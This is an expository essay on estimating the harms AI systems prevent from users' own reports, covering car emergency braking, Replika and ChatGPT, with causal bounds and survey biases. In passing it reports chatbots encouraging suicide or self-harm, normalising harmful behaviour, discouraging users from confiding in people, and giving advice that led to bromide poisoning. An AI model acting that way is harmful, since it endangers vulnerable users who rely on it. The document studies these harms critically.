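# Measuring the harms AI systems prevent when the evidence is users' own reports

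## What it means to say that a system prevented a harm

A system prevents a harm when the harm would have happened without the system but did not happen with it. Many products that use artificial intelligence exist mainly to prevent harms. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision, medical software warns a doctor about a diagnosis that may be wrong, and security tools block intruders before they reach a company's files. Regulators, insurers and manufacturers want to know how much harm these systems prevent, and much of the evidence comes from users who say that the system saved them. A prevented crash leaves no wreckage or police file, so a user who reports one is making a claim about an event that never took place.

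*'The Car Stopped Itself'*, an article on the electric-car news site InsideEVs, describes a driver whose 2023 Tesla Model Y braked hard on its own as she eased into a left turn at a busy intersection. A moment later, another vehicle ran the red light. She described the event on TikTok and credited the car with avoiding a serious crash. Neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance packages, was active, but she confirmed that Collision Avoidance Assist, a standard safety feature, was on.

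Her statement is a reported prevention, meaning a user's statement that the system stopped a harm. It is true only if the car did the braking, the two vehicles were about to collide, and nothing else, including her own braking, would have prevented the collision. Whether the car braked is the easiest of these conditions to check, but users can get even that wrong. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes a Tesla that left the road in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. A driver can make the same mistake when crediting the software with preventing a crash.

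Whether a collision would have occurred is harder to establish, because it depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the system had been absent or different. Some drivers state the counterfactual outright. Tony Sweet, whose Subaru braked when another car cut across his lane, told the American magazine Consumer Reports that without the system "there would have been an accident of possibly fatal consequence". Sweet knows how close the other car came, but neither he nor anyone else saw what would have happened if the Subaru had not braked.

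### Comparators and near misses

A caused harm is one that happened with the system and would not have happened without it, such as a rear-end collision after an unneeded emergency stop on a motorway. Net benefit is the number of prevented harms minus the number of caused harms, over the same people and the same period. Baseline risk is the chance of the harm over a stated period without the system, and effectiveness is the proportion by which the system lowers that risk. If 2% of drivers would crash in a year without the system and 1% with it, the baseline risk is 2% and the effectiveness is 50%.

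All of these quantities depend on the comparator, meaning what the analyst compares the system with, which could be no system, an older version, another tool or a competent human. The choice can greatly change the result. In the tests summarized in *Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the American motoring club AAA, cars of model year 2024 avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. Compared with a car that does nothing when nobody brakes, the 2024 system prevents all of the test collisions. It prevents 49% of them compared with the older systems, and might prevent very few compared with an alert driver who can see the obstacle clearly.

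It is also becoming harder to compare cars that have a safety system with cars that don't. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator has proposed moving the deadline for more robust automatic braking on new cars from September 2029 to September 2031. Once nearly every new car has automatic braking, the only cars without it will be old ones, which differ from new cars in their drivers, tyres and much else.

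Two parties can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about whether the system prevented a harm or caused one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The car is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so instead of alerting him it steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Had it done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. The manufacturer compares the outcome with doing nothing and concludes that the car prevented a worse harm, but Bob compares it with being alerted and concludes that the car harmed him, because he believes he would have swerved around the vehicle unhurt.

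A series of favorable comparisons also does not guarantee that the last option is better than the first. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical tuberculosis example with six grades of outcome, from death to full cure. At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A manufacturer could therefore show that each version of a product helps more users than it harms, relative to the previous version, even though the latest version leaves most users worse off than no product at all. This problem does not arise when the outcome is yes or no, such as crash or no crash.

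A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not. In some near misses the system protects the person, as the Model Y driver says her car did. In others the software drifts towards a barrier or fails to detect a pedestrian, and the driver takes over in time. Condon notes that drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving must keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take control at any moment. A rescue by the driver is evidence of risk that the system adds, because the danger would not have arisen without the system. Both kinds of near miss leave the car undamaged, so a tally of "crashes avoided" that does not separate them can count crashes the driver prevented as crashes the software prevented.

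### What outcome rates can and cannot show

For one user over a stated period, let Y0 equal 1 if the harm happens without the system and 0 if it does not. Let Y1 equal 1 if the harm happens with the system and 0 if it does not. Each user has both values, but we can observe only one, because the user either had the system or did not. Let p0 be the share of users with Y0 = 1, which is the baseline risk, and p1 the share with Y1 = 1.

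Users then fall into four groups. Some are safe either way, some are harmed either way, some have a prevented harm (Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0) and some have a caused harm (Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1). The people who would be harmed without the system are those with a prevented harm plus those harmed either way:

p0 = prevented + harmed either way

The people who are harmed with the system are those with a caused harm plus those harmed either way:

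p1 = caused + harmed either way

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term:

p0 − p1 = prevented − caused

A trial that assigns the system at random can measure p0 and p1 as precisely as its size allows. But because no participant is in both arms, the outcomes of even a perfect trial give only the net benefit, not how many people the system saved and how many it hurt.

The two rates do limit the prevented share. It equals p0 − p1 plus the caused share, and neither share can be negative, so the prevented share is at least max(0, p0 − p1). Everyone with a prevented harm would be harmed without the system and is unharmed with it, so the prevented share is at most min(p0, 1 − p1). *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives these limits in general form and shows that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

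Take p0 = 2% and p1 = 1%. The limits are 1% and 2%. The table shows the two extremes for 10,000 users.

| Kind of user | Y0 | Y1 | Fewest prevented harms | Most prevented harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe either way | 0 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,700 |
| Prevented harm | 1 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Caused harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmed either way | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Both columns give 200 harms without the system and 100 with it, so no trial could tell them apart. In one column the system saves 100 people and harms nobody, while in the other it saves 200 and harms 100 who would have been fine. Outcomes alone also can't identify the people in the "prevented harm" row, because with the system they are unharmed, like the thousands who were safe either way.

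Tian and Pearl also define probabilities for particular individuals. One matches the claim in a user's report: the probability that a person who had the system and came to no harm would have come to harm without it. They call this the probability of sufficiency, because it is the probability that the absence of the system would have been enough to produce the harm. In a randomised comparison it equals the prevented share divided by the unharmed share, 1 − p1. With the rates above, it lies between 1.0% and 2.0%, so the claim "it saved me" is very probably false for a user picked at random from the unharmed.

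The Model Y driver differs from a random user because her car braked and another car ran a red light. Among drivers in that position, the baseline risk is far higher than 2% a year. Judging whether the system prevented a harm requires knowing how much higher, but nobody has a comparison group of drivers in that position without the system.

A companion quantity, the probability of necessity, applies to a person who had no system and was harmed. It is the chance that the system would have prevented the harm, and here it lies between 50% and 100%. The lower end is the effectiveness. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often required a doubled risk before holding an exposure responsible for an injury, and that this is a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the true probability can be well above the lower end.

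More data can narrow the range without giving an exact figure. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, work through a trial in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. From the trial alone, they can conclude that the treatment made the difference for between 28% and 49% of patients and harmed up to 21%. Adding an observational study of the same population, without random assignment, narrows the share who benefited to between 28% and 44% and the share who were harmed to at most 16%.

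### The assumption that the system never causes harm

Analysts often get an exact figure by assuming monotonicity, which means that the system never causes harm, so no user has Y0 = 0 and Y1 = 1. The caused share is then zero, and the prevented share equals its lower limit, p0 − p1. In the example, the system prevented harm to exactly 1% of users. Tian and Pearl show that an experiment can then determine the prevented share, although nobody observes both outcomes for one person.

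The monotonicity assumption suits a seat-belt reminder better than a system that acts on its own. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports a complaint by eleven drivers who allege that cars with automatic emergency braking stopped suddenly and without warning. The allegations are unproven, and the French transport ministry is looking into possible software or sensor faults. In a 2017 Consumer Reports survey, owners said that about 18% of vehicles with automatic braking had at some point braked without a good reason. Most needless stops cause nothing worse than a fright, but a few on busy roads can cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened, which would violate monotonicity.

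Advice can cause harm even when it improves average results. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that shows an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses for a medical image, and requires the expert to choose from it. Overall accuracy can rise, but an expert who would have given the right answer alone must fail whenever the list omits it. To calculate how often the software causes harm, they assume monotonicity, meaning that shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a success into a failure. They call this assumption natural but unverifiable, because it compares two answers that the same expert cannot both give to the same case. A weaker version, about success rates, can be tested by experiment but gives only a range for how often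 the software causes harm.

Watson and Beckers raise the more basic doubt that chance may play a real part in what happens, so that even a complete description of the traffic, the road and the driver fixes only the odds of a crash. The limits of 1% and 2% would still hold, but monotonicity would become very demanding, because in every exact situation either the car with the system must be certain to escape harm or the car without it must be certain to suffer it. They propose assuming instead that the system never raises the probability of harm in any situation, which gives quite different numbers. If all 10,000 users faced the same 2% risk without the system and the same 1% risk with it, and chance decided the two outcomes independently, 198 would have a prevented harm and 98 a caused harm. The caused harms would be due to chance, since the system had lowered every user's risk.

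A weaker assumption allows the system to cause some harm but sets a ceiling on it. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) attributes this "limited harm" assumption to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. If engineers can show that needless braking injures at most 0.1% of users, the prevented share in the example lies between 1% and 1.1%. The analyst must then defend the ceiling, but can use logs and crash investigations to do so. If an analyst assumes monotonicity when it fails, p0 − p1 understates the harms the system prevents, and the analysis misses the ones it causes.

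### Hard cases

Whether a system prevented a harm can depend on which driver it is compared with. InsideEVs' *Tesla Auto Emergency Braking Saves Model 3 From Crash* describes a video in which a Tesla stops itself behind other traffic. The driver admits that the car did the stopping and seems inattentive, and according to the article, an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The system therefore probably prevented a crash compared with what this driver would have done that day, but not compared with what a competent driver would have done. Headlines about a "save" rarely specify the comparison.

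Now suppose the driver looked away because she trusted the car. If the counterfactual removes the system only at the instant of braking, she is still looking at her phone and crashes, so the system prevented the crash. If the counterfactual is a car that never had the system, she is watching the road and brakes in time, so the system only cancelled a risk it had created. The driver naturally makes the first comparison. A decision about whether to install the system in a million cars needs the second, because the loss of attention is an effect of the system.

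A harm that a system blocks can also happen later or to someone else. A security program that blocks an attacker on Tuesday has prevented a harm for that week, but if the same attacker gets in by another route on Friday, it has prevented nothing over the month. If the attacker gives up and robs another company instead, the program has prevented harm to one company and caused harm to another. A car that brakes to avoid a collision in front may be hit from behind. Net benefit therefore has to be measured over a fixed population and a fixed period, and a count limited to customers can show a gain when society as a whole has none. A system can also make a harm less severe without preventing the event. Tesla's documentation describes its braking feature as a way to avoid an impact or reduce its severity, and slowing a crash from 50 mph to 15 mph may prevent a death without preventing the crash.

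Finally, two safeguards may each have been enough to prevent a harm. For example, a car's automatic brakes might come on half a second before the driver would have responded to its collision warning. Either safeguard alone would have prevented the crash, so by the definition neither one did, although together they plainly did. The opposite error occurs when both safeguards are necessary. Each then counts as having prevented the same crash, and adding their separate tallies gives two prevented crashes instead of one. Prevented harms should therefore be counted by comparing whole sets of safeguards, and the total can't be reliably divided among the individual safeguards.

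### The counterfactual account of harm

The definitions used here are a simple form of philosophers' counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula. The formula compares the person's actual outcome with the outcome she would have had under a chosen default action, and scores both by how good they are for her. Any shortfall is harm and any surplus is benefit. The paper proves that the average difference in outcomes between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This is the equation for p0 − p1, with degrees of harm instead of a yes or no.

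An example from Richens and colleagues shows why deaths prevented should be counted separately from deaths caused. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a trial would rate them equal. But the first prevents death in 30% of patients and causes none, while the second prevents death in 40% and causes it in 10%, who would have recovered without treatment. Doctors prefer the first, and Richens and colleagues argue that a system that uses only outcome rates cannot reproduce that preference.

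The best-known objection to the simple account concerns pre-emption. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him, which seems absurd. Beckers and colleagues treat such cases as a failure of the simple account and base their own definition on a richer theory of causation. Richens and colleagues reply that the objection confuses two effects. The total effect of Alice's theft includes its effect on Eve, and it leaves Bob no worse off. The direct effect holds Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was. Since Eve took nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them, so Alice harmed him directly.

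The same method handles the car with two safeguards. The automatic brakes directly prevented the crash if we hold fixed that the driver did not brake, but they had no total effect if, without them, she would have braked in response to the warning. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who is free to choose which paths to include can tailor the result. This is a real weakness when counting prevented harms, because a company that can choose case by case will find the direct effect more flattering whenever a second safeguard stood behind its own. Richens and colleagues answer that every statement about a treatment's effect already needs a stated baseline. That is a good defence of the formula, but its users must still fix the comparator and the paths before they look at the cases. Decisions about deployment should use the total effect, since people get the whole system along with everything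 it changes around them.

### Four kinds of evidence

Apart from randomised trials, four kinds of evidence can help show how often a system prevents harm. A self-report gives one person's belief about what would have happened without the system (Y0), formed after an event in which they could see only what happened with it (Y1). Claims data, insurers' records of the losses policyholders claimed for, give rates of harm for groups with and without the system. Telemetry, the data a device or program automatically records about its own use and actions, shows what the system did and sometimes lets engineers reconstruct what would have happened had it done nothing. A natural experiment uses events outside the researchers' control, such as a staggered rollout, to compare people who have the system with people who don't but may otherwise be similar.

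## What users report, and how they come to believe it

Self-reports are the easiest of these to collect, and for driver assistance they cover tens of thousands of cars.

### Owners of cars with safety features

In 2019 the magazine Consumer Reports surveyed the owners of about 72,000 vehicles that had features such as automatic braking. CBS News' *Most Drivers Say Safety Tech Has Saved Them From Crashes* reports that about 57% of respondents said the features had helped prevent a collision. Among owners with blind spot warning, which lights a signal in or near the side mirror when another vehicle is alongside, 60% said it had helped them avoid a crash, the highest share of any feature. The share was 52% for rear cross-traffic alert, which warns a reversing driver about vehicles approaching from the side, and 47% for forward-collision warning and automatic braking taken together. The Denver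 Channel reports 31% for lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance.

These figures cover cars from model years 2015 to 2019, according to The Truth About Cars' *Survey Suggests Most Motorists Dig Advanced Driving Aids* (2019), and automatic braking has improved a great deal since. Two newer surveys mainly measured whether drivers want or like such features, not whether the features had helped them avoid a crash. In AAA's *2025 Interests in Semi-Autonomous Features* (2025), 64% of American drivers said they would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking on their next vehicle. In Consumer Reports' *Most Drivers Like New Advanced Safety Technology, CR Survey Says*, which covers more than 47,000 members with cars from model years 2017 to 2022, satisfaction with automatic braking was 59%.

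The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has interviewed car owners about whether their collision avoidance features helped prevent a collision. *Experiences of model year 2011 Dodge and Jeep owners with collision avoidance* (Cicchino and McCartt, 2015) covers 215 owners with forward-collision warning and 215 with blind spot monitoring and rear cross-path detection. In the first group, 54% believed the warning had helped prevent a collision, and more than three-quarters of the second group believed this of each of their features.

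An earlier round of interviews, in summer 2012, covered 472 Volvo owners, most of whose cars had a system that brakes automatically at low speed. About a third of these owners had felt the car brake by itself when they believed they were at risk of crashing, and about a fifth thought it had prevented a crash. So roughly two in five of the owners who had felt the car brake this way did not conclude that it had prevented a crash.

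| Feature | 2013 interviews | 2017 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot warning | over 75% | 35% | 60% |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | over 75% | – | 52% |
| Forward-collision warning | 54% | – | 47%, with automatic braking |
| Lane systems | – | 7%, lane keeping only | 31% |

The ranking of the features is fairly stable, but the percentages are not. In 2017 Consumer Reports found that blind spot warning had helped prevent accidents for 35% of the vehicles that had it. Two years later the figure was 60%, and the magazine has since written that two-thirds of users in its earlier surveys credited the feature. The rise more likely came from a change in the question, the mix of owners or how long they had had their cars than from the technology, which did not become nearly twice as good in two years. Any of these changes could move the figure by more than a real improvement would.

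Even the stable order may reflect how often owners notice a feature and so have a chance to credit it. In 2017 Consumer Reports pointed out that owners saw blind spot and cross-traffic warnings work every day, but might not appreciate forward warning or automatic braking until one of them helped avoid a collision. Yet the magazine also cited a 50% cut in rear-end crashes for cars with both forward warning and automatic braking, which owners credited less.

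The word "helped" makes the figures even harder to interpret. A warning that sounds as the driver is already reaching for the brake has arguably helped, but it prevented no harm, because the driver would have avoided the crash without it. The 57% therefore includes both drivers who would otherwise have crashed and drivers who only felt supported.

### Chatbot users

The best-known figure for chatbots comes from a survey of users of Replika, an AI companion app. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. They recruited the students in late 2021 by emailing people chosen at random from a list of the app's users, and gave each a $20 gift card for completing a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes. Thirteen questions invited free-text answers,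 which the researchers sorted by the kind of benefit described. Thirty students, or 3%, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

The paper does not make clear which harm the thirty students avoided. Its abstract refers to halted suicidal thoughts, but its results section refers to attempts that did not happen, and far more people have such thoughts than act on them. The 3% is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the 1,006 students had ever been suicidal, so thirty could be most of those at risk or a small fraction. Other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it, since nobody asked about it directly.

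The paper's "Comparison Group" consists of the other 976 users. The thirty users who credited the app were more likely than this group to report depression (23% against 6%) and more inclined to see Replika as human-like. The comparison can't show what would have happened to the thirty without Replika, because everyone in the survey had it. Maples and colleagues write that, partly because of selection bias, the positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about efficacy.

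Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz of the University of Vermont published a formal criticism in the same journal in November 2025. They objected that the paper left out how the company markets Replika and took the company's account of its product at face value, according to SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*. An openly hostile blog post by one of the critics, The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), reprints the response from Maples and colleagues, who said that marketing was outside the study's scope, that they had contacted the company only for information their ethics board needed, and that the first author's education company had no financial connection to the research. Maples, Cerit and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024) had already named the funder, a Stanford institute.

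The blog's strongest objection is that people who choose a companion app, many of them perhaps for romance or sex, differ from students in general, and that a survey without an experiment cannot establish cause. The blog concedes that it would have been acceptable for the paper simply to state the thirty reports and call for follow-up work.

Others have since stated the result more strongly than the survey supports. The headline of a Euronews story, *AI chatbot Replika helped students avoid suicide* (Carbonaro, 2024), presents the students' belief as fact. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the 3% as a finding about Replika users, without saying they were students. The Luddite quotes a podcast host who, discussing the study with the app's chief executive, spoke of reducing suicides "by something like 25% or more".

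Replika has also changed since the survey was done in 2021, so the survey doesn't show how later versions affect users. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* points out that the survey came before 2023, when some users complained of sexual aggression from their companions and others said that the sudden removal of romantic role play had pushed them into crisis. The article also describes screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide.

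A study with better comparisons found less favourable results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". It compared their posts, for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum, with those of similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. The Replika users' language of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased. Yet in interviews with 18 users of companion apps, many described emotional support and a safe place to express themselves, along with worries about over-reliance. People may turn to a companion when their lives are already getting worse, and matching on past posts only partly corrects for this. Language is also a rough proxy for illness. Even so, users can be grateful for an app while their mental health worsens on average.

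The same person can report both help and harm. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About 75% said that the conversations were helpful often or very often, and only 3% said that they were harmful that often. But when asked about specific behaviours, 54% reported that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, the share was 90.5%. Some of these exchanges probably did no damage, but questions about helpfulness alone would have missed them.

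Accounts of physical illness are easier to check. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) describes such stories as increasingly common and tells the story of Bethany Crystal, who woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually found a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the number of platelets and increase bleeding, which confirms that the danger was real. It is uncertain when she would have sought care without ChatGPT, and she says only that she may not have reached the emergency room in time. The same article describes a man who consumed sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, and suffered paranoia and hallucinations. Clinicians also have opinions about what AI prevents, for example in clinics that use AI Consult, a tool that reviews their decisions.

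The best recent figures for the general public measure use and perceived helpfulness rather than prevented harm. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. In the survey, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the health users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. A clear explanation of a normal blood test is helpful but prevents no harm, and a chatbot that wrongly reassures someone with an early cancer may also seem very helpful at the time.

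### Noticing a danger

Before reporting that an AI system prevented a harm, a user notices a danger, judges that it would have ended badly, credits the system with preventing that outcome, and remembers the event.

Many users learn of the danger from the system itself. A driver hears an alarm, looks up, sees brake lights and takes the alarm as proof that a crash was coming. In the 2017 Consumer Reports survey, about 45% of vehicles with forward-collision warning had given at least one false alert, counting only the alerts that owners recognised as false. Drivers can easily recognise a false alarm on an empty road, but when an alarm sounds too readily behind a slowing car, they can't tell it from a necessary one.

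Drivers also confuse one system with another. About a fifth of the Volvo owners with the optional technology package were confused about which system had activated. Cicchino and McCartt suspect a similar mix-up among owners who said they waited for the forward-collision alert before braking. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or distance, also alerts the driver when the car needs more braking, even if no crash is imminent. An owner who mistakes that alert for a collision warning may count a prevented crash when there was hardly any danger.

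Other errors lower the count of prevented harms. Consumer Reports says the best forward warning and automatic braking systems are the ones drivers don't notice. If a car brakes a little earlier or harder than the driver intended, she may think she stopped in time by herself. A driver may also fail to register the danger. Researchers at the University of Nottingham recorded 11 occasions on which a driver looked directly at an oncoming motorcycle but could not remember it a few seconds later. If the car had warned these drivers, they might well have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

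### Judging how it would have ended

Next the user has to imagine what would have happened without the system. Much depends on this step. In the Volvo interviews, owners who had felt similar braking in apparently similar danger reached opposite conclusions. Tony Sweet, the Subaru owner from the 2017 survey, had no doubt that he would have crashed. His certainty is understandable, but it came from a frightening second or two in which he could not test whether he would have avoided the crash himself.

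Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as having been likely all along. After a near miss on the road, people know that nobody got hurt, so hindsight alone should make the danger look smaller and reports rarer. Fear probably has the opposite effect, because it is easier to picture the crash in detail than the many ways the danger might have passed without one. In medicine, hindsight is more likely to inflate the claim that harm was prevented. Once a patient knows that the spots on her legs came from a bleeding disorder, they seem to have been an emergency from the start, and she finds it hard to recall how uncertain the situation was.

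The driver may also overlook how she would have reacted without the alarm. She might still have looked up and braked hard, so a sudden stop or a minor bump is often as plausible as the serious collision she describes.

### Giving the credit

People tend to take credit for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones. A driver with this self-serving bias will remember her own quick braking and forget the alarm that prompted it, so the bias should reduce reported preventions. Many drivers would also rather not say that the car saved them, because that often means admitting they weren't paying attention. One Toyota owner did admit it in the later Consumer Reports survey, crediting forward-collision warning with preventing crashes when he was "distracted or a car stopped suddenly".

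Paying for a safety package also gives users a reason to believe that it works, which can bias their reports in its favour. The Volvo owners accepted the optional collision-avoidance package more readily than the automatic braking that came as standard. They may have been defending their purchase, but people who value safety are also more likely to buy the package, and it did more than the standard system. More than 90% of the Dodge and Jeep owners wanted each of their features again on their next vehicle, which could come from satisfaction, loyalty or a real benefit.

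Owners can also credit a car with abilities it doesn't have. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018), in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 1,212 owners for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They chose people whose cars had at least three of the relevant features as standard equipment, so the survey didn't depend on drivers knowing what their cars had. Many owners, and for some features a majority, misunderstood or did not know what the technology could and could not do. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 72% of 370 owners of adaptive cruise control were unaware of some of its important limitations. An owner who believes that a system watches for everything is likely to credit it after almost any narrow escape.

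The main difficulty with chatbots is that users often had other help available. In 2021, when a Replika user wrote words linked to depression or suicide, the app immediately referred them to human services such as a crisis hotline. The thirty students were also more likely than other users to seek guidance from academic counsellors. Some of them may have survived because of a hotline or a counsellor, and others because the crisis would have passed anyway. Of the people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. A user who is also in treatment can truthfully say that the chatbot helped, but can hardly tell how much of the improvement came from it.

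Users can approve of a chatbot's suggestion even when it has no detectable link to a change in their behaviour. In the same survey, 98% of those whom a chatbot had pointed to professional or crisis support thought a chatbot should do this. Yet the researchers detected no link between such suggestions and contacting a professional, or putting off acting on urges to self-harm. People who said the chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These are correlations in a small sample, and people who already had someone to turn to may have prompted the suggestion.

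### Remembering

Drivers forget near-accidents quickly. Chapman and Underwood (2000), in *Forgetting near-accidents*, first gave drivers microcassette recorders to keep in their cars and had them report any near-accident after each journey. The recordings confirmed that drivers who rely on memory greatly underestimate how many near-accidents they have had. The main study then followed 80 drivers for a year and collected over 400 reports or recollections of near-accidents from more than 7,000 journeys. The researchers estimated that after a delay of up to two weeks, drivers no longer reported about 80% of incidents. Drivers remembered near-accidents longest when they were serious or when they admitted blame.

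An owner survey that asks about years of driving therefore captures only a small fraction of the relevant events. The events drivers remember are more serious than typical ones. They are also more often the driver's fault, and those are the events where a safety feature could help most. A loud warning or a sudden stop may also fix an event in memory. If so, drivers will remember the near misses in which the car intervened and forget the ones they handled alone, and they will overestimate the car's share of interventions. Chapman and Underwood did not study warning systems, so the effect of warnings and stops on memory is a conjecture.

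People also forget details. *Immediate and Delayed Recall of Simulated L2 Motor Vehicle Accident Details* (2026), which concerns crashes in partly automated cars, notes that courts often rely on testimony collected weeks to years after the event, and that delayed recall is generally less complete. The forgotten detail could be the most important one, such as whether the driver was already braking.

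### Who is left to answer

Users' own reports can reveal deaths that an AI system prevented but not deaths that it caused, because only survivors can fill in a questionnaire. Suppose that over a year a companion app prevents ten suicides and causes ten others. A survey at the end of the year could find ten people who say the app saved their lives and no reports of the deaths it caused, although its net benefit is zero. This bias would remain even if every survivor knew what would have happened without the app and answered truthfully.

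Samples also lose people for less drastic reasons, with the same effect. Maples and colleagues accepted only students who had used Replika for more than a month, so anyone who gave up after a bad first week could not take part. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who feel more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI are chatbot health users, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned, so the people rating helpfulness were already more favorable toward AI. The Volvo interviewers got answers from 21% to 30% of owners in each group. According to the headline of Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026), a fifth of drivers turn off their safety features, which leaves them little chance to credit those features with preventing harm.

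The stories that reach the news are an even more selective sample. A chatbot that sends everyone with an unusual rash to the emergency room will be right about a few of them. Those few have a story worth telling, while someone who waited six hours to learn that the rash was an allergy usually doesn't. Companies worsen the imbalance by repeating the good stories. According to 404 Media, Replika's founder has cited the suicide findings on podcasts to promote the app.

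### The case for listening to users

Self-reports can go wrong in many ways, but discarding them altogether would be a mistake because some events leave no other trace. Police have no record of a lane change that a driver abandoned because a warning light came on in the mirror. Maples and colleagues note that many students hide suicidal thoughts and that people disclose them more readily in an anonymous assessment. A hospital or insurer may never learn of a crisis that ended in a conversation, so a study that used only official records would miss it.

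Users can also explain how a system helped, which researchers cannot learn from a difference between two crash rates. In the 2019 survey, a Prius driver said she would have hit a speeding motorcyclist without the blind spot warning. She may have overstated how certain a collision was, but engineers can recreate that kind of situation on a test track.

People's reasons for turning to a chatbot help determine what it should be compared with. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people for their reasons, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 31% cited the cost of professional help. One participant feared that if she were admitted to hospital, nobody would be there to look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. A therapist is the wrong comparison in her case, because without the chatbot she may have told no one.

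Reports of harm that chatbots caused should be held to the same standard as reports of harm they prevented. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These adolescents' memories can be wrong too, and those with the worst experiences may have been more or less willing to answer. But a saved conversation can confirm or refute their claim about what the chatbot wrote. It can't settle a claim like "It stopped me from killing myself," which is about what the user would have done without the chatbot.

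Surveys can therefore gain a good deal by asking users what they observed. An interviewer could ask what the driver was looking at, whether she had begun to brake, which warning came on and how far away the other car was. Chapman and Underwood's study showed that drivers will record such details after each journey, before they forget most of them. Analysts could then compare the answers with the car's data and judge separately whether a crash would have followed.

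## Why rare harms make self-reports overstate prevention

Better questions will reduce mistaken reports but won't eliminate them. When a harm is rare, a system can prevent it for only a few users, but nearly all the others could report a prevention by mistake. Even a low false report rate (the share of users with no prevented harm who report one anyway) can produce more false reports than there are real preventions.

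### 575 reports for 100 prevented harms

Suppose 10,000 people use a safety system for a year. As in the earlier example, 2% of them would suffer the harm without it, and the system prevents half of those harms. Assume it causes none, so it prevents a harm for 100 users and not for the other 9,900. A survey asks everyone whether the system saved them. Of the 100, 80% say yes, and so do 5% of the 9,900.

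| | Report a prevention | Report nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No prevented harm | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The survey collects 575 reports, nearly six times the true number of prevented harms, and only about one report in seven is correct. The users in this example are fairly reliable, since 95% of those with nothing to report say so. The survey still overcounts because users with nothing to report outnumber those the system saved by 99 to 1. Even if all 100 people the system saved reported nothing, there would be 495 reports, almost five times the true number.

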